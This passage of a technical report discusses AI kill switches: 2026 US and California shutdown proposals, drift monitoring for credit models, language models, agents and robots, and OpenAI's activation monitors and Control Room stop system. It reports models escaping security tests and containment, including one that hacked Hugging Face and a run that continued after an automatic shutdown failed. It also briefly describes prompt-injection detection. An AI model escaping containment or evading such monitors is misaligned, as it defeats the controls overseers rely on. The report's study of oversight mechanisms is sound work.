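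Even the stricter monitoring Dolin and colleagues propose doesn't include an automatic halt. A hospital would first test whether the data had changed. If they had, it would test whether performance had fallen by more than a clinically chosen tolerance, then identify the affected patients, collect labels for them and recalibrate the model. The second test would prevent many needless halts, but it requires true outcomes, so the hospital would also need a rule for what the model does while staff wait for them.

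### The kill-switch proposals of 2026

US politicians proposed several AI kill switches in 2026, mainly in response to incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a security test and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Days later, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) in the House of Representatives.

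*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill that would require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. The bill sets out a graduated response, from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown, and includes duties to report incidents and preserve records.

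The first trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes as a model taking a risky action its developer did not intend. The second, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, is unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A model receiving unfamiliar inputs would meet neither condition until it did something risky or harmful.

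The lender's own model would be far outside the bill's scope. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model trained with large amounts of computing power. Defying an emergency shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. But a lender that rents such a model could lose it suddenly because of an incident in another industry, so its fallback has to work even when its drift monitor shows nothing unusual.

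The bill was still in committee in mid-September. By late November, Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the session between the election and the new Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If it doesn't pass before that session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Feldgoise and colleagues also list a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a House bill from Representative Kean. They describe the kill switches in the recent proposals as ways to interrupt or restrict a system during a harmful or unwanted incident.

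SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the most advanced models to implement shutdown capabilities, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that after the incidents of 2026, he revived the idea in an executive order on 18 September.

The order directed state agencies to consult experts and produce recommendations within two months, but it didn't create a kill switch or set a trigger for one. *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances ‘Kill Switch’* (2026) reports that the experts were to consider an emergency shutoff for advanced models, with an independent organisation checking that it keeps working.

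*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes expert recommendations released on 18 November. They include verified shutdown protocols at AI companies and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would use that authority when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to a 2026 report in the Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch*. The experts also want companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. These changes need legislation, which lawmakers can propose when they return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with them to pass it.

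| Proposal | Who could order a stop | What would trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Loss of control, or unintended conduct causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
| California's September order | Nobody, since it only asked for recommendations | None |
| California's November recommendations | State officials | An emergency in which the company refuses to contain its system |

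### Who decides to stop

Under these proposals, someone has to recognise an emergency before anything stops. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, warns that people may have to decide before they have all the information. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation adds that a company may not want to use its switch, even if the switch is easy to build, because a shutdown costs the company money and helps its competitors.

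An automatic trigger would partly solve both problems, because the company chooses the threshold before it knows what a particular halt will cost. Nitzberg suggests a similar hardware mechanism, a chip that works only while it receives a regular message from the authorities. But someone would still have to decide when to withhold the message.

A single legal drift limit would be a poor solution. The hospital experiment with drift bands showed that the same drift can score higher in larger batches, so the limit could stop a model at a large hospital and leave it running at a small one.

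The rule on repeated trades in RTS 6 is a better precedent. It requires an automatic stop and a person's approval to restart, but lets the firm choose how many repetitions trigger the stop. A regulator could treat drift the same way by requiring firms to choose a statistic and a threshold in advance, justify them with the kind of test results in the lender's acceptance report, and record every halt and restart. Firms might set the threshold so high that the switch never trips, so the regulator would also have to check which injected faults it detects.

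## Language models, agents and robots

The lender's credit model takes 20 known features as input, and the lender holds every application used to train it. A company that rents a general-purpose language model, which answers text with text, has neither a fixed set of features nor the training data. The developer trained the model on a vast amount of writing and usually keeps the details secret, so the company can't compare its inputs with that writing. A customer can also phrase one question in thousands of ways, paste in a contract or change language halfway through, so almost every message is new in its wording.

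People also often pay for language models to handle new material. A lawyer asks about a contract signed yesterday, and a programmer wants code that nobody has written before. A switch that halted the model on unfamiliar text would interrupt this work. Familiar text doesn't guarantee a good answer either. A model trained on thousands of pages about loans may still get one lender's early repayment fee wrong.

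A training regime includes the inputs on which somebody showed that the model works. That part of the definition is still usable, but only in a narrow deployment where people can check the answers.

### A reference from checked conversations

Suppose the lender rents a language model to answer borrowers' questions about their existing loans. In a trial, staff read 5,000 conversations and judge 96% of the answers correct. Those conversations can serve as reference data. If only three of them were about bankruptcy but 10% of this week's conversations are, the lender doesn't know whether the model handles bankruptcy well, just as it didn't know about the farmers.

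The model also reads the lender's instructions and any documents that the software retrieves for it. An outdated fee table could enter every prompt while borrowers keep asking the same questions, so the lender needs to monitor the documents separately. It also needs to record the model's version, because if the vendor replaces the model, the 96% applies only to the old one, even if the inputs haven't changed.

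Microsoft uses a reference of this kind on a much larger scale. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, a system for office software with hundreds of millions of users. Privacy rules prevent staff from reading users' requests, so a language model inside the protected environment labels each session by intent, tone, type of document wanted and similar attributes. These labels and directly measured properties, such as language and length, make up 21 dimensions. Only the labels leave the protected environment, and the system compares their distribution with that of the test set developers use to evaluate the product.

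For each dimension, ProxyDrift computes d, the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence on a scale from 0 to 1. It then shuffles the test set's shares among the categories 50,000 times to find the average distance that a random arrangement would give, and computes

alignment = 1 − d / average shuffled distance

with negative results set to zero. In the lender's case, suppose 60% of the checked conversations concern repayments, 30% fees and 10% financial hardship, while the live shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. The distance is 0.125 and the average shuffled distance is 0.296, so the alignment is 0.58. Levit and colleagues call anything from a third to two thirds "average". To combine the dimensions, they give more weight to those that experts consider important and less to those that largely repeat another.

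The alignment score is a poor trigger for a halt as it stands. Shuffling categories doesn't measure how much the shares vary by chance, so a sample of 50 conversations gets the same score as a sample of 50,000 with the same shares. Levit and colleagues use the scores for dashboards and to build new test sets, whose overall alignment with live traffic is about 0.9. For a kill switch, a new test set should become the reference only after someone has checked the model's answers on it.

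### Distances between texts

Labels can't reveal a change that their designers didn't think of. Embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes from each input, don't depend on a fixed set of categories. The usual measure for two embeddings u and v is the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine distance between two embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing text, is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) uses it to look for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. The method first fine-tunes embedding models on pairs of prompts, each a clean prompt and the same prompt after an injection, which makes the two kinds easier to separate. It then compares the embeddings in a pair and treats a large distance as a possible sign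 of attack.

A drift monitor has no clean version of a borrower's message to compare it with, so it has to compare a window of messages with a set of reference messages. Comparing the two average embeddings is quick but insensitive, because if a tenth of the messages move to a new topic, the average moves only a tenth of the way towards it. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), or a classifier trained to separate live from reference messages, uses more of the information in the messages.

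A monitor can also use the model's activations, the numbers its internal layers compute for each token (a word or part of a word). *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) tests whether a response's activations differ from those of its prompt, which may indicate that the model has made something up. The test counts the prompt tokens whose nearest neighbour, among all the tokens, is another prompt token. With 100 prompt tokens and 50 response tokens, the count would be about 66 by chance and 100 if the two groups were completely separate. The test performs about as well as established kernel and graph methods, but it examines one exchange at a time. To measure drift, the lender would replace the prompt with reference conversations and the response with live ones.

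Embeddings and activations are comparable only within one version of a model. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) examines safety classifiers that use a language model's embeddings to detect toxic text and that usually stay the same when the language model is updated. It simulates updates by adding noise to the embeddings, shifting them in one direction or rotating them. If an update rotates every embedding by the same angle, the new embeddings keep their distances from each other but change their distances from the stored reference embeddings, so a drift monitor would trip although no borrower had changed. The lender can recompute the reference after each update or use a separate embedding model that it never updates.

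Drift is easier to test in safety classifiers because their task is narrow. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) monitors the scores of several such classifiers. The monitor detected the shift in 694 of 800 test cases (86.8%), where a detection counted only if the monitor also raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. The average delay was 40 or 46 steps, depending on the window length. The slowest detection took 94 steps, for Meta's Llama Guard on text that switches between languages, perhaps because Llama Guard's scores hardly respond to this kind of shift.

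False alarm rates ranged from 2% to 10% across the classifiers. Each limit was the 97th percentile of the peak values from only 50 streams without drift, roughly the second-highest peak. The actual false alarm rate for such a limit can be anywhere from about 0.5% to 11%, so noise in the limits could explain the whole spread. The rates apply to a single test stream, not to a year of use.

None of these distances shows whether the answers are right. To find out, the lender could have staff check a random sample each day and a second model grade the rest, as Zhang and colleagues did with exam-style questions.

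### Ending an agent's run early

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, for example by searching a database, running code and then writing a report. Two agents can take quite different steps in response to the same request, so the request alone is a weak predictor of whether a run will succeed, and the steps provide more evidence.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, start with a verifier, a second model that scores the run after each step. The obvious rule is to stop the run when the score drops below some limit. But a long run gives the score many chances to dip, which is the repeated testing problem that the lender's daily checks have. E-valuator instead computes a ratio from all the scores so far:

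M = probability of these scores in a failing run / probability of these scores in a successful run

It learns this ratio from past runs with known outcomes. For each step, a logistic regression estimates the chance of success from the scores so far. If 60% of past runs succeeded and the regression now estimates a 20% chance of success for the current run, M is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4), or 6.

If the ratio were exact, Ville's inequality would set the limit, and stopping runs when M reaches 10 would stop at most 10% of the successful ones. Because the ratio is only an estimate, E-valuator instead records the highest M reached by each successful run in a separate set, then chooses a limit that few of those peaks exceed, with a margin that accounts for the size of the set. With the settings in the experiments, the method never stops a run unless this set has at least 116 successful runs for a 5%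 cap on false alarms, or at least 765 for a 1% cap.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested it on six datasets with three agents. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, when the user accepts stopping up to 40% of successful runs.

| Stopping rule | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw score | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratio, limit from Ville's inequality | 84% | 41% |
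| Verifier's score, limit set from past runs | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

E-valuator caught more failing runs than the other rule that stayed within the cap, but it also stopped 31% of successful runs, which would be intolerable in most businesses. That rate is acceptable only where stopping a run does little harm, for instance because the agent can try again.

The token savings are also smaller than they first appear. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. Skipping a random 16% of the problems would have kept about 84% of the accuracy for the same number of tokens. At best, E-valuator kept 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens. The other rules needed more than 98% of the tokens to match E-valuator's accuracy on MATH, because they stopped failing runs later.

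A test on a run answers a different question from a test on inputs.

| | Drift check on inputs | E-valuator |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | A window of many cases | One run, after every step |
| What it assumes until the evidence says otherwise | The inputs match the reference data | The run will succeed |
| Data needed in advance | Inputs from a period when the model worked | Runs with known outcomes |
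| What a trip stops | The model | That run |

E-valuator's test depends on how well an agent's steps score, so an agent can pass on an unfamiliar task or fail on a routine one. This avoids many of the needless halts that harmless drift causes. But the cap on false alarms holds only for runs like those used to set the threshold. If the tasks change, good runs may start to look bad, or the verifier may give bad runs high scores. The lender can still use an input monitor to decide when to collect new runs and set the threshold again.

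The number of stopped runs can also trigger a kill switch for the whole agent. Suppose 60% of 1,000 daily runs succeed, and the test stops 5% of the successful runs and 60% of the failures, or 270 runs a day. If the success rate falls to 50%, the test stops 325 runs a day. That increase of 55 is almost four times the usual daily variation, so the lender would notice the decline the same day without waiting for final outcomes, as long as the verifier still works.

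### Robots in unfamiliar scenes

A robot's policy is the model that turns its inputs, camera images and joint readings, into movements. The robot's surroundings change all the time, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis, argues that a robot in the real world will inevitably meet situations outside its training data, however capable its policy becomes. The robot needs to react within seconds, so it can't wait for a window of 1,000 cases.

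Unusual movement is an unreliable sign of failure. Many new robot policies are generative, meaning they draw each action from a range of possibilities. A robot reaching past a cup may go left on one attempt and right on the next, and both can be fine. The thesis presents a monitor called Sentinel, which checks whether the policy's successive plans agree with one another. Sentinel also uses a model that processes images and text to assess whether the task is progressing. This second check is meant for cases such as a robot repeating the same failed grasp, which the first check would miss because the plans are consistent.

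*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) checks for both unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions. To measure unfamiliarity, it trains one network to copy the outputs of another, fixed network on observations from training. The copying error is larger on observations unlike those, so it serves as a score. A second score measures how widely the policy's proposed actions vary. The monitor raises an alarm only when both scores are high over a short period, which lets the robot keep working in a new but manageable scene. However, it can miss a failure when the policy consistently proposes the wrong actions in an unfamiliar scene.

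*SAFECAST* (2026) applies failure detection to vision-language-action models, which also take instructions in words. It trains and calibrates the detector on contrast sets, groups of closely matched cases, which should make it harder for the detector to rely on irrelevant details such as the colour of a table.

False stops quickly become a nuisance because a robot's monitor checks so often. Suppose a robot packs 60 orders an hour and its monitor checks it ten times a second. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the robot stops 3.6 times an hour. If each restart takes a person five minutes, the robot is idle for about 18 minutes of every working hour. Setting the limit from the highest score in each successful run, as E-valuator does, controls the share of successful runs that are falsely stopped. Capping that share at 1% would mean about 0.6 false stops an hour.

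After a drift alarm, a robot arm above an empty table can freeze, but one holding a pan of hot oil may have to put the pan down before it stops, or hand control to a remote operator.

### Stops that respond to behaviour

AI companies have begun to build automatic stops for their most powerful models, but these respond to what a model does or to an order from staff, rather than to drift in the model's inputs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring the company introduced after the Hugging Face incident. Classifiers process the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to more compute-intensive automated investigators, which check for unauthorised access, data theft and similar conduct. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

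These classifiers use the same kind of data as an activation-based drift monitor, but they detect signs of particular bad conduct, while a drift monitor responds to any departure from the reference. The classifiers can therefore avoid flagging a model that is solving a new kind of problem, but they may miss misconduct they weren't trained to detect.

When the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

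A kill switch can fail even after monitoring detects a problem. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown didn't work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Detection took up a small part of the total delay, as it did in the lender's rehearsal.

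OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping research jobs. A monitor or a member of staff marks a job for stopping, and the software that runs the model refuses the job's next request for output. This takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. The system works even if researchers haven't built a stop into their own programs. If Control Room goes down, model output also stops, much as the lender's gate closes when its permit expires. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, adds an automatic trigger that stops the job and pages security staff if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

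The lender could use this kind of stop, with a fixed list of forbidden actions, for an agent that can move money. It wouldn't replace the drift check on the chatbot, because a chatbot that gives bankrupt borrowers bad advice doesn't breach a security boundary, and each answer may look normal. The rise in questions about bankruptcy could be the lender's first warning.
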